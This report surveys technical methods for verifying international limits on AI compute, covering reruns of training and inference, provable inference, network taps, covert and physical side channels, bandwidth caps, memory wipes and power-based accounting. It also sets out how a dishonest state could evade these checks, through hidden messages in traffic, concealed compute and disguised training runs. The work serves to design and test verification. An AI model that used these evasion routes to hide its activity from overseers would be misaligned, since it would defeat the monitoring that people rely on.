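A random data order works only if the data exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data for step 5,000 are attempts by the model produced by step 4,999, so nobody can commit to them in advance or shuffle them across the run. The problem is milder when training deliberately moves from easy to hard material, because part of the order can still be random.

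Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the prover did not generate the data in a way that makes forgery easier. The prover could hand over the program that generated the data. The verifier would load a checkpoint, repeat some of the attempts, rescore them and rerun the weight update. It could also require the tasks to be in random order, though it cannot fix the order of the attempts.

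This gives the verifier more to reproduce. An agent may also have trained by using live websites or other programs that have since changed. The prover would then have to save the responses the agent received, and the verifier would need evidence that they are genuine. If a network tap hashed the responses as they arrived, the verifier could check that nobody altered them later, but the prover could still have set up the website to send fake responses.

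### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round most of the numbers in a neural network, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. An AI chip divides a sum among thousands of parallel threads, and on many GPUs the order of the additions depends on which thread finishes first. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word, and the model then generates every later word from a different text.

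Recomputing an answer can give a different result even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always chooses the most probable word. *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) studied Qwen3 models at this setting on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, examining request order, stored compiled code, the individual device and the state of the server as sources of variation. To reproduce an answer exactly, a verifier may therefore need a record of the server's operating conditions as well as the model and the prompt.

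Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact reruns of inference and offer a fix for each. If the program picks words at random, the prover can record the seed, the starting number of the random number generator. Some models send each input to only a few of their many "experts", and which experts they use can depend on the other requests the chip is handling. In that case, the verifier has to rerun the whole batch, so one check may bring many other users' prompts into the trusted cluster.

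Rounding differences disappear if the model uses whole numbers, because the order of addition no longer affects the result. Both sides must still use the same rule for numbers that grow too large and round identically in the few steps that involve division. Faulty hardware can also change a result, but Baker and colleagues cite studies that found only up to one or up to thirty temporary memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Because these errors are so rare, the verifier can repeat a calculation when the results differ widely.

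### Who pays for exact reproduction

Rerunning a sample takes little compute, but making it reproducible may take a lot. The verifier picks its sample after the prover has done the work, so the prover has to make every request reproducible, even though the verifier will rerun almost none of them. If reproducible software were 10 percent slower, a fleet of 200,000 chips would lose the output of 20,000 so that the verifier could check a few thousand requests a day. That loss alone would use up the 10 percent of hardware cost that Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept for verification equipment.

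Baker and colleagues expect the burden to be low for inference, based on the available methods, but they give no measurement. Many developers already convert their models to whole numbers to make them faster. But a model trained in an 8-bit floating-point format gains no speed from the conversion on an H100, so its owner would be converting it only for the verifier. Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own TPU chips, which shows that exact reproduction is possible even for a very large training run. Determinism is less convenient on GPUs, which perform better when the order of operations can vary, according to a Google employee quoted by Baker and colleagues. The burden would therefore depend on which chips a country owns.

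The verifier could also accept small differences. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, takes compact fingerprints of activations, the intermediate values inside a model. Unlike ordinary hashes, these fingerprints are similar when the activations are similar. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and it worked across different types of GPU. With this approach, the fleet would not have to run slower software. It is less clear how well the method would work against a state that searches for deviations small enough to leave the fingerprint almost unchanged.

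For training, Choi and colleagues found in some experiments that random hardware variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. A tolerance can work in that situation, but a forger may exploit all of it in every one of 10,000 intervals. Requiring exact reproduction prevents this. The extra effort may be justified for the large training runs that an agreement limits, even if the verifier accepts approximate matches for ordinary inference.

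### Proving the calculation with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs would spare the prover from giving its weights to the verifier's computer, but the main obstacle has been the amount of computation they require. At the 2026 AViD workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had reduced that amount over two years. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report concluded that real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years.

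On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic presents it as a way for users to check which model answered them, and says such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve works in two stages:

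1. The provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. For each request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds, without access to the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The proving work grows only with the active weights, which is one reason FlashProve is fast. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve reaches its full speed on batches of 24 requests.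 *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it proves about 17 tokens a second on a single request, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute.

Proving an answer still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, measured across runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. These figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and are relative to the same model running on eight H100s. A provider that wanted to prove every answer would need at least 70 chips producing proofs for each chip serving users.

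Sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. A daily audit of 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each covers about 3.1 million tokens, and one H100 could generate the proofs in less than eight hours. Rerunning the requests would take only five to seven minutes of GPU time, but the verifier would need access to the weights and a secure place to run them. For a model of this size, the proofs may well cost less than building and guarding such a place.

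FlashProve is not ready for auditing declared workloads, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for a long document or most work by AI agents. The proofs used a 4-bit version of the model, while the comparison run used an 8-bit format. An audit would need proofs that match the exact tokens the provider's normal software served. The system's central security guarantees have machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol in those proofs and the working code all agree.

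Proving less takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of the calculation using a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which anyone can check one entry without seeing the rest. The provider then reveals entries along randomly chosen paths. On models including Llama-2-7B, this greatly shortened proving times that had been on the order of minutes. The verifier gives up some certainty because the check again depends on a random sample.

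Proofs of training are further from practical use. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab told the AViD workshop about work on proving other properties of a model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. The difficulty is the size of training runs. If proving a training run also took 70 times as much computation as the run itself, a three-month run would take more than 17 years to prove on the same chips. Proving a random 1 percent of it would still take about two months.

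Until such proofs exist, a proof of inference establishes which weights produced an answer but not how the prover obtained them. An agreement could allow only models whose training history has been checked, and the verifier would compare each commitment with a list of approved models. This would catch a provider that served an unapproved model under an approved name, but not one that served the approved model and used the same chips for undeclared training at other times.

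## Whether network traffic can reveal undeclared workloads

An undeclared job leaves traces in the network. Someone has to send the chips instructions and data, the chips have to exchange intermediate results if the job is too big for one machine, and the finished result has to reach whoever requested it. A verifier with taps on the cables that carry this traffic can look for any that the declared jobs don't explain.

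What the comparison proves depends on where the taps are. Cankaya's April 2026 research note on network taps goes through the options from the data centre's outer wall inwards. The costs below are for equipment only, as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Place of the tap | What passes through | What good records would support | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Prompts, answers, staff logins, file transfers | No undeclared result left the building | About 0.01% |
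| Storage network | Datasets, model weights, checkpoints | The chips loaded and saved only declared models and data | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of machines | Gradients and other intermediate values | Distant chips did not train together | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | The same values, between neighbouring chips | The chips in one rack ran only declared calculations | No estimate |

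A tap misses traffic that stays below its level in the network. A tap between pods records what the pods send each other but not what the machines within a pod send each other. All traffic with the outside world crosses the network's edge, whichever chip it comes from. Cankaya therefore argues that a verifier who could record and check everything at the edge would in principle need no other taps.

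Edge taps can show that no undeclared result has left a facility so far, but not that no undeclared work took place there. Cankaya and colleagues accept that a device at the edge only stops results from getting out and does not directly prevent hidden work. A government could train a forbidden model, leave the weights on a disk inside the building and collect them on the day it withdraws from the agreement.

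### Recording everything at the edge

Complete recording is affordable at the edge because text takes up so little space. Cankaya calculates the traffic for 32 servers with 256 GPUs, using figures published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A DeepSeek server that writes answers produces about 14,800 tokens a second. If six of the 32 servers read prompts and 26 write answers, roughly DeepSeek's own ratio, the group produces

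26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second.

Each token usually leaves in a wrapper of labels. In OpenAI's format, the single word "Hello" takes up 228 characters, which Cankaya rounds up to 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

The incoming prompts add only about 1.8 MB per second. A cheap 10 Gb/s network card could monitor the whole group. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs contains just under 800 such groups and would send out about 600 Gb/s.

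Real traffic may be much heavier, since Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. The cost estimate therefore allows for a hundred times as much. It includes 300 optical transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture) at $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add about 0.01 percent to the cost. Guards and inspections to stop anyone from laying a cable around the taps would cost extra.

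Storing the original traffic for later challenges is affordable too. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing text would take up 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since the prover could save space by compressing the text or by rebuilding the wrappers when needed instead of storing them.

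The verifier stores only hashes, but both sides have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. Anyone holding the hash of a single token could identify the token by trying all of the roughly 200,000 in a language model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, and recommend at least ten tokens per message or about 100 packets per hash.

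Hashing longer stretches of traffic protects secrets better but makes each check require more computation. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to submit both prompts when the verifier challenges that hash. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the verifier would have to rerun the whole month's computation to check it.

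### Taps on storage and between pods

A storage tap records which datasets the chips read, which weights they load and when they save a checkpoint. It can expose an undeclared model as the chips load it, but not extra use of a declared model that is already in memory. Cankaya thinks the verifier could hash all storage traffic. Because this traffic comes in bursts, several groups of machines can share one set of tap processors, as long as the prover doesn't let them all peak at once. DeepSeek's storage system, for example, peaks at about 40 GB per second but averages 3 GB per second.

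The links between pods matter most for training. Large runs usually train many copies of a model on different data, and the copies have to combine their gradients regularly. For the 256 GPUs in the example, these links can carry up to 204.8 terabits per second, which is too much to store in full and about 270,000 times what the same chips send out of the building.

Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every link and recording a random sample. An optical switch connects one of the 256 links at a time to a recording device, and the prover cannot predict which. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2 percent of the $12 million cost of the group of machines. The share can rise to 1.5 percent at lower levels, where the operator may first have to replace optical parts that don't work with splitters.

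A small sample is enough to catch a long training run. Suppose the switch picks a new link every second, and a forbidden run sends data constantly over one of the 256 links. The chance that the verifier captures nothing in an hour is (255/256)³⁶⁰⁰, less than one in a million. If the run communicates for only one second each hour, it still produces 2,160 bursts in three months, and the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 4,700.

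The verifier then has to identify the traffic it has captured. Cankaya would require the prover to label each transfer with its job, training step and position in the model, so that the verifier can rerun that part and compare the results. Even an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original, and any difference changes the hash completely, so the taps may have to store the samples rather than only their hashes.

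Splitters also take light from the live link. Measurements at Meta show that many links in a large fleet have little light to spare, and Cankaya expects that diverting 10 percent of it would measurably increase failures. Even a brief failure can interrupt a training job that spans thousands of chips. Installing one optical switch for every 256 chips would also require about 390,000 switches for the 100 million H100-equivalents that the note expects worldwide by 2027, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with edge taps, adding storage taps over the following months or year, and extending coverage between pods over several years.

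### Can the hashing keep up?

Engineers have begun to test whether a device can hash the traffic on a fast internal link as it passes. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports bench tests at 400 Gb/s. A link of that speed carries 595 million packets a second at the smallest packet size. A 32-core server running the faster algorithms kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but no algorithm kept up when they were 512 bytes or shorter.

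The company also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, which reached only about 162 Gb/s because its memory was too slow. A full server for each link would take up too much space in a data centre with more than 10,000 links. Amodo Design concluded that some verification plans will probably need FPGAs or custom chips. Cankaya estimates that hashing and sorting 400 Gb/s would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA, but Amodo Design had not yet tested one.

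The choice of algorithm also affects who can check the tap. The fastest algorithms in the test, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key, which makes it harder for the prover to forge a record. In Cankaya's scheme, however, the prover would need that key to recompute every hash and check that the tap isn't leaking secrets. BLAKE3, which works without a key, reached full speed only with packets of 9,000 bytes.

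Work on installing the taps securely is further behind. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists assurance of correct tap installation, physical security and audits as "not on track". Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, wants a competent team to attack a complete system in a working data centre within 18 months.

### Copper, giant pods and encryption

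Within a rack, chips usually communicate over copper. Passive splitters don't work on copper, so a tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, which adds delay. Cankaya describes two solutions, a modified network switch and a modified signal booster, and both need the manufacturer's cooperation. Production would be at least a year away.

This gap is growing as racks get larger. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through copper, and a planned successor, the NVL576, has 576 processors. Cankaya warns that one such rack could train what now counts as a frontier model, though this would take very fast chips or a lot of time. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, each processor would have to be about 22 times as fast as an H100. A single rack could train smaller forbidden models much more easily.

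Google's pods leave a similar gap on a larger scale. A pod can contain more than 9,000 TPU chips, so an entire frontier training run could finish without sending anything through a tap between pods. Some links inside a pod are optical, but they carry light in both directions on the same fibre and have little signal strength to spare, so it is hard to split off a copy of the signal. The verifier would have to rely on edge and storage taps or wait for new equipment.

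Encryption is a problem only if the operator cannot supply the keys. With ordinary encryption, the operator can keep the keys and give them to the auditing computers after the connection closes. Confidential computing is designed to hide the keys even from the operator, so nobody may be able to decrypt the recorded traffic later. Nvidia plans to extend confidential computing across its systems, and some on-chip verification schemes depend on it. An agreement that combined those schemes with network taps would have to leave the tapped links unencrypted or find another way to give the auditing computers access. Cankaya finds that most frontier computing currently runs on unencrypted internal networks, including those connecting Google's and Amazon's chips.

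### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

A prover might also hide results in traffic that the tap does record, for example in the arbitrary fields of packet headers. The capacity of such a covert channel is the number of free bits in each event multiplied by the number of events per second. One hidden bit in each of 1,000 connections a second adds up to about 10 MB a day.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to clean packet headers and timing. To keep connections working, the device has to store the original header values and translate replies back, which takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. It also has to fix the order in which packets from different connections leave, because a prover that controls thousands of connections could otherwise encode information in that order.

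Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but in those designs only one party trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The device leaves the content of messages alone, and some of that content is hard to verify. A data centre may report the temperature of its chips, for example, and nobody can recompute what the last digit should have been. Cankaya would limit how often such reports leave and prescribe their exact format. With these rules in place, the note estimates that about 100 bits per second could still leak through the edge taps of a cluster with 100,000 GPUs. Cankaya calls such figures "informed guesses at best", and nobody has checked them against real traffic. At that rate, the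 prover could smuggle out

100 × 86,400 / 8 ≈ 1.08 million bytes, or about 1 MB a day.

A model with 500 GB of weights would take more than 1,200 years to leak. The leak would also be far too slow for a secret chatbot service, since sending out even 0.1 percent of the cluster's output would require 1.6 to 3.2 million bits per second. But a megabyte holds as much text as a few novels, so someone could run a hidden model on a problem inside the building for weeks and send out a one-page answer.

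Cankaya and colleagues give a much higher worst case, about 40 million bits per second for 200,000 GPUs, enough to move a terabyte in less than three days. They assume that reruns cannot reproduce a model's answers exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, in which a prover can hide about 0.1 bits per token. If a cluster produces 100 million tokens a second, a limit of 100 bits per second allows only a millionth of a bit per token. The low estimate therefore depends on nearly exact reruns, at least if the prover controls all the answers.

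Exact reruns may be feasible. In April 2026, DeepSeek released software that gives identical results however the operator groups requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest adding a little random noise when the model selects each token, to mask any hidden signal.

The remaining channels are much smaller. A prover could fake hardware faults and encode a message in the moments when answers break off. At the failure rate that Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 faults a day, enough to send only about 1,000 bits. The verifier would notice if faults became much more frequent.

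### Paths around the taps

Taps at the network edge are of little use if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys routes such as radio waves, sound, power lines and cooling water. Blocking all leakage would be extremely difficult, so the paper proposes tolerating a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years, and leaking a 500 GB model would take about 25 years.

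Physics sets the limit for each route, through the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI would do this with metal enclosures and filters that weaken the signal, and with transmitters that add noise. Sensors and unannounced inspections would force the prover to use weak signals and small hidden devices.

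The parts would cost an estimated 1 percent or less of the price of the monitored cluster. This estimate comes from three weeks of research that included no test in a data centre. Even if the defences work as planned, 5,000 bits per second could still leak out. That is 54 MB a day, fifty times the low estimate for the edge taps, which is too slow to move large models out but enough for a lot of text.

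### Limiting communication instead of reading it

A verifier may not need to record internal traffic if the cables are too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry the tokens of users' requests but not the gradients exchanged in training. A verifier can use these limits to bound how much data moves without seeing its contents.

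*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compares training and inference traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In each training step, every copy of the model sends about 1.34 TB of gradients and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, that is roughly 270 GB per second in both directions combined. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model to users needs only about 1.4 MB per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

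They built a small prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher, the co-author of the 2024 proposal. It had two servers, each with two older Nvidia A100 GPUs. Training two different models produced 2 to 3 GB per second of traffic between the servers, while answering text prompts produced about 10 KB per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at about 700 KB per second.

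The prototype also detected DiLoCo, a method designed to reduce communication by having each server train on its own for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second. These bursts would trigger an alarm set at 1 MB per second. A hard cap at that level might only delay training, because 100 GB can pass through in about 28 hours. Larger models would have more data to exchange, so their delays would be longer.

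The tests did not cover some important kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends most of its time generating attempts, which produces network traffic similar to that of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether reinforcement learning could run within the limit. Their monitor was software running on the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover could easily falsify the readings. They mention that Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter using separate network processors.

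Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a stricter arrangement. Each group of 72 GPUs gets a 1 Gb/s connection, and a router sends users' requests to random groups, so that the groups cannot easily pass training data to one another. By the paper's analysis, training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size it assumes for current frontier models, would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as normal. An AI model produced this analysis, and nobody had yet built or attacked the system.

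The figure of 350 assumes the proposed cap of 1 Gb/s and would fall to 35 at 10 Gb/s. It also assumes that the forbidden model is too big for one group's memory, so the design gives less protection against models of today's size or smaller. A cap much lower than 1 Gb/s would disrupt ordinary service. At Cankaya's 250 bytes per token, 72 GPUs send out about 27 MB per second, which is roughly a fifth of the proposed cap but 19 times the 1.4 MB per second in the DeepSeek-R1 example. An operator could meet the lower cap only by stripping the wrappers from the tokens before they leave the group.

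AI agents would also need some redesign, because Lucid Computing would restrict the groups to inference. An agent that searches the web or runs code would have to do so on other machines and send each result back as a new request.

In return, the verifier needs no access to weights or prompts, and nobody has to make the model's calculations reproducible. This makes caps attractive if data centres reopen for inference first after a shutdown. However, caps cannot show which model is running or what people use it for. Cankaya argues that rules on approved models and forbidden uses require evidence about individual workloads, because distinguishing training from inference provides too little information.

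Loading a model also briefly exceeds the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on.

### Clearing the memory

Neither taps nor caps reveal what is stored on the machines. A prover could load a forbidden model before the taps arrive, or train one slowly within a single copper-wired rack. The verifier can deal with both by having the prover erase everything at regular intervals and then load only declared models through a tapped link.

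The difficulty is proving that the prover really erased everything. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* uses a method called proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends a short random starting value.
2. The prover's machines use it to calculate a huge set of numbers and fill all their memory with them.
3. The verifier asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply.

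The prover can reply in time only if it has stored the numbers. In the test, a cheater could perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation within the time limit, while recomputing a missing number for main memory would take at least 65,536 steps. The machines have to fill all their memory at the same time, or the prover could move hidden data from one to another.

The memory and disks of a whole rack hold about 500 TB. If the prover kept back 0.5 TB for a hidden model, it would fail one challenge in a thousand on average, so about 3,000 challenges would be enough, as in the audits of user requests.

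Amodo Design wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and cleared more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory as well as an attached drive. It then estimated from tests on Nvidia H200 hardware that wiping one tray of a GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without disks. With 15 TB of disks, it could take more than 24 hours, because the drives slow sharply once their fast cache is full. A weekly wipe would therefore take up about 0.4 percent of working time without disks and 14 percent with them. Keeping the disks outside the trays would shorten the wipe, but the verifier would then have to check them separately.

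A three-month training run could not survive weekly wipes unless the prover saved its progress elsewhere. If the prover used the storage network, the taps could record the transfer. Sending 500 GB out through a covert channel would take decades if the limits above hold. The remaining option is a hidden drive, which inspectors would have to find. They would also have to account for the memory in network switches, which Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe, and for the small part of each machine that must stay intact to run the wipe. The company aims to keep that part below one gigabyte.

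Wiping also destroys any evidence of what the chips did during the week. If they spent the week working on a forbidden question with a declared model, and the answer fits on a page, the prover could send the answer out through a covert channel before the wipe. To catch that, the verifier would need some other evidence that the chips had done more work than the declared traffic accounts for.

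## Whether power measurements can reveal undeclared workloads

Chips use electricity even when their work leaves no trace in the network. A verifier with power meters can therefore attempt compute accounting, comparing the compute the chips could have delivered with the compute needed for the declared work. A large gap suggests undeclared work. The verifier still needs recomputation to confirm the declared work.

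Power draw easily distinguishes a busy chip from an idle one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle Nvidia A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, and a busy A100 draws several times as much. Working out how many operations a busy chip has performed is much harder.

### Why watts do not give operations

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as

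P = r × F + P₀.

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead, such as leakage current and cooling. To calculate F, the verifier would subtract P₀ from P and divide by r, but r varies with the work, which the prover chooses. On the A100, operations took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, so 200 watts could power anywhere from about 10 trillion to about 254 trillion operations per second.

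Most of this difference comes from the number format, which changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied accounted for a factor of almost two, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The chip's voltage, which rises with its clock speed, probably adds a factor of about 1.5, but the researchers could not control the clock on this platform.

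An exact count of operations would still not show how much of the work was useful. During training, programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, because storing and fetching them can take longer. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) measures all operations, including repeated ones, as a share of the chip's theoretical peak, while model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations the model needs. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

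### Three methods of accounting

Baker and colleagues propose three methods, which differ in what the verifier has to estimate. The simplest is to assume that the prover ran its declared work efficiently. Meters on the cables that feed the servers show how many hours the chips were active, and the verifier calculates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU).

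Suppose a prover runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The declared run would take 5.6 million chip-hours at an MFU of 50 percent and 7.0 million at 40 percent.

The verifier does not know which figure is right. If it assumes 50 percent and an honest prover reached 40, about 1.6 million chip-hours look suspicious, although nearly all of them went into the declared run. If it assumes 40 percent and the prover reached 50, the prover can hide 1.4 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need more than three years to complete a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 100,000 chips would need four months.

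Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume an MFU that is achievable in practice but high enough that a prover gains nothing by being more efficient than expected. Training runs already commonly reach about 50 percent. The verifier could also help an inefficient prover reach the assumed figure, perhaps in return for part of the savings, though this would mean giving technology to a rival. Some inefficiency is deliberate, because an operator that wants to answer users quickly may have to accept lower output per chip.

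A second method converts the measured energy into operations:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt.

P(t) is the chips' power at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule. The declared work then explains

operations explained = declared FLOP × HFU / MFU.

The ratio HFU / MFU accounts for repeated operations. If the declared run repeated one operation for every four it needed, the ratio would be 1.25, and the chips would have performed 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier that assumed no repetition would be unable to explain 2.5 × 10²⁴ of them, even though the prover was honest. An agreement could limit repetition, but banning it would make training much less efficient. The method suits inference better than training because inference normally involves no repetition.

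The last method matches physical signatures, such as the pattern of power draw over time:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose signature matches declared work.

The verifier can record the expected signature on its own chips, or the prover may be able to calculate it in advance. Signatures can also support the estimate of MFU, because a new algorithm that made the prover unexpectedly efficient might also change the signature. But Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the hours it saved.

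### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work a dishonest prover could hide from a verifier that measures only total energy. The prover does best by running the declared work as cheaply as possible. Because the verifier has to allow for more expensive versions of the same work, the prover can spend the difference on hidden operations. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. As a share of the chip's capacity, it can therefore be no larger than the smaller of these two amounts:

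h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

(1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. The term b covers uncertainty about the overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, measured energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each and run twice as fast, so γ is 2. The overhead term is about 0.26. The prover can hide the most work when the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, where both expressions give about 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the slower 16-bit operations.

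This ceiling assumes that every cost is as favourable to the prover as possible at the same time. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could have used. More information lowers the ceiling:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
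| Also what the declared work costs, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden operations cost as much as those in a real language model the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns the declared work. An antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but nobody has a method ready for use. The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions about what the prover is hiding. All the measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, and an external meter would add its own errors.

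If the results held for 100,000 A100s, hidden work would reach 10²⁶ operations in about three months at 0.41 of capacity, or about 21 months at 0.059. These would be 8-bit operations, which Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, the ceiling in the first row falls from 1.16 to 0.66, which is still far too high to enforce a training cap on a large fleet.

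### Recognising training by its signature

Signature matching is used to identify what kind of work a chip did, rather than how much. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discussed how cloud providers might distinguish AI from other computing, and training from other AI work. Scher and Thiergart expected classifying work by power use to be difficult against a state. They thought it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the prover's code, so that it could record correctly labelled examples.

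In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe a classifier that reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. On 1,404 runs across nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. It also worked almost perfectly on a type of chip absent from its training data, provided that the data covered the other eight. Researchers had already used similar measurements to find hidden cryptocurrency mining, the paper notes.

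Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat the classifier. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier after each round. It learned to recognise every disguise in its training, but detected between 43 and 87 percent of those they designed using knowledge of its inner workings and withheld from training. An operator who controls the software could also evade detection by reporting false readings, so the scheme needs secure on-chip mechanisms.

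A sensor outside the chip removes that option. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

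Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier trained on three of the disguises detected the fourth at least 99 percent of the time, except when the fourth was the one in which the chip updated few weights and spent most of its time on inference. It caught only 48 to 88 percent of those recordings. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. However, the rule was designed for a known disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well power measurements would detect a new disguise that a state might invent.

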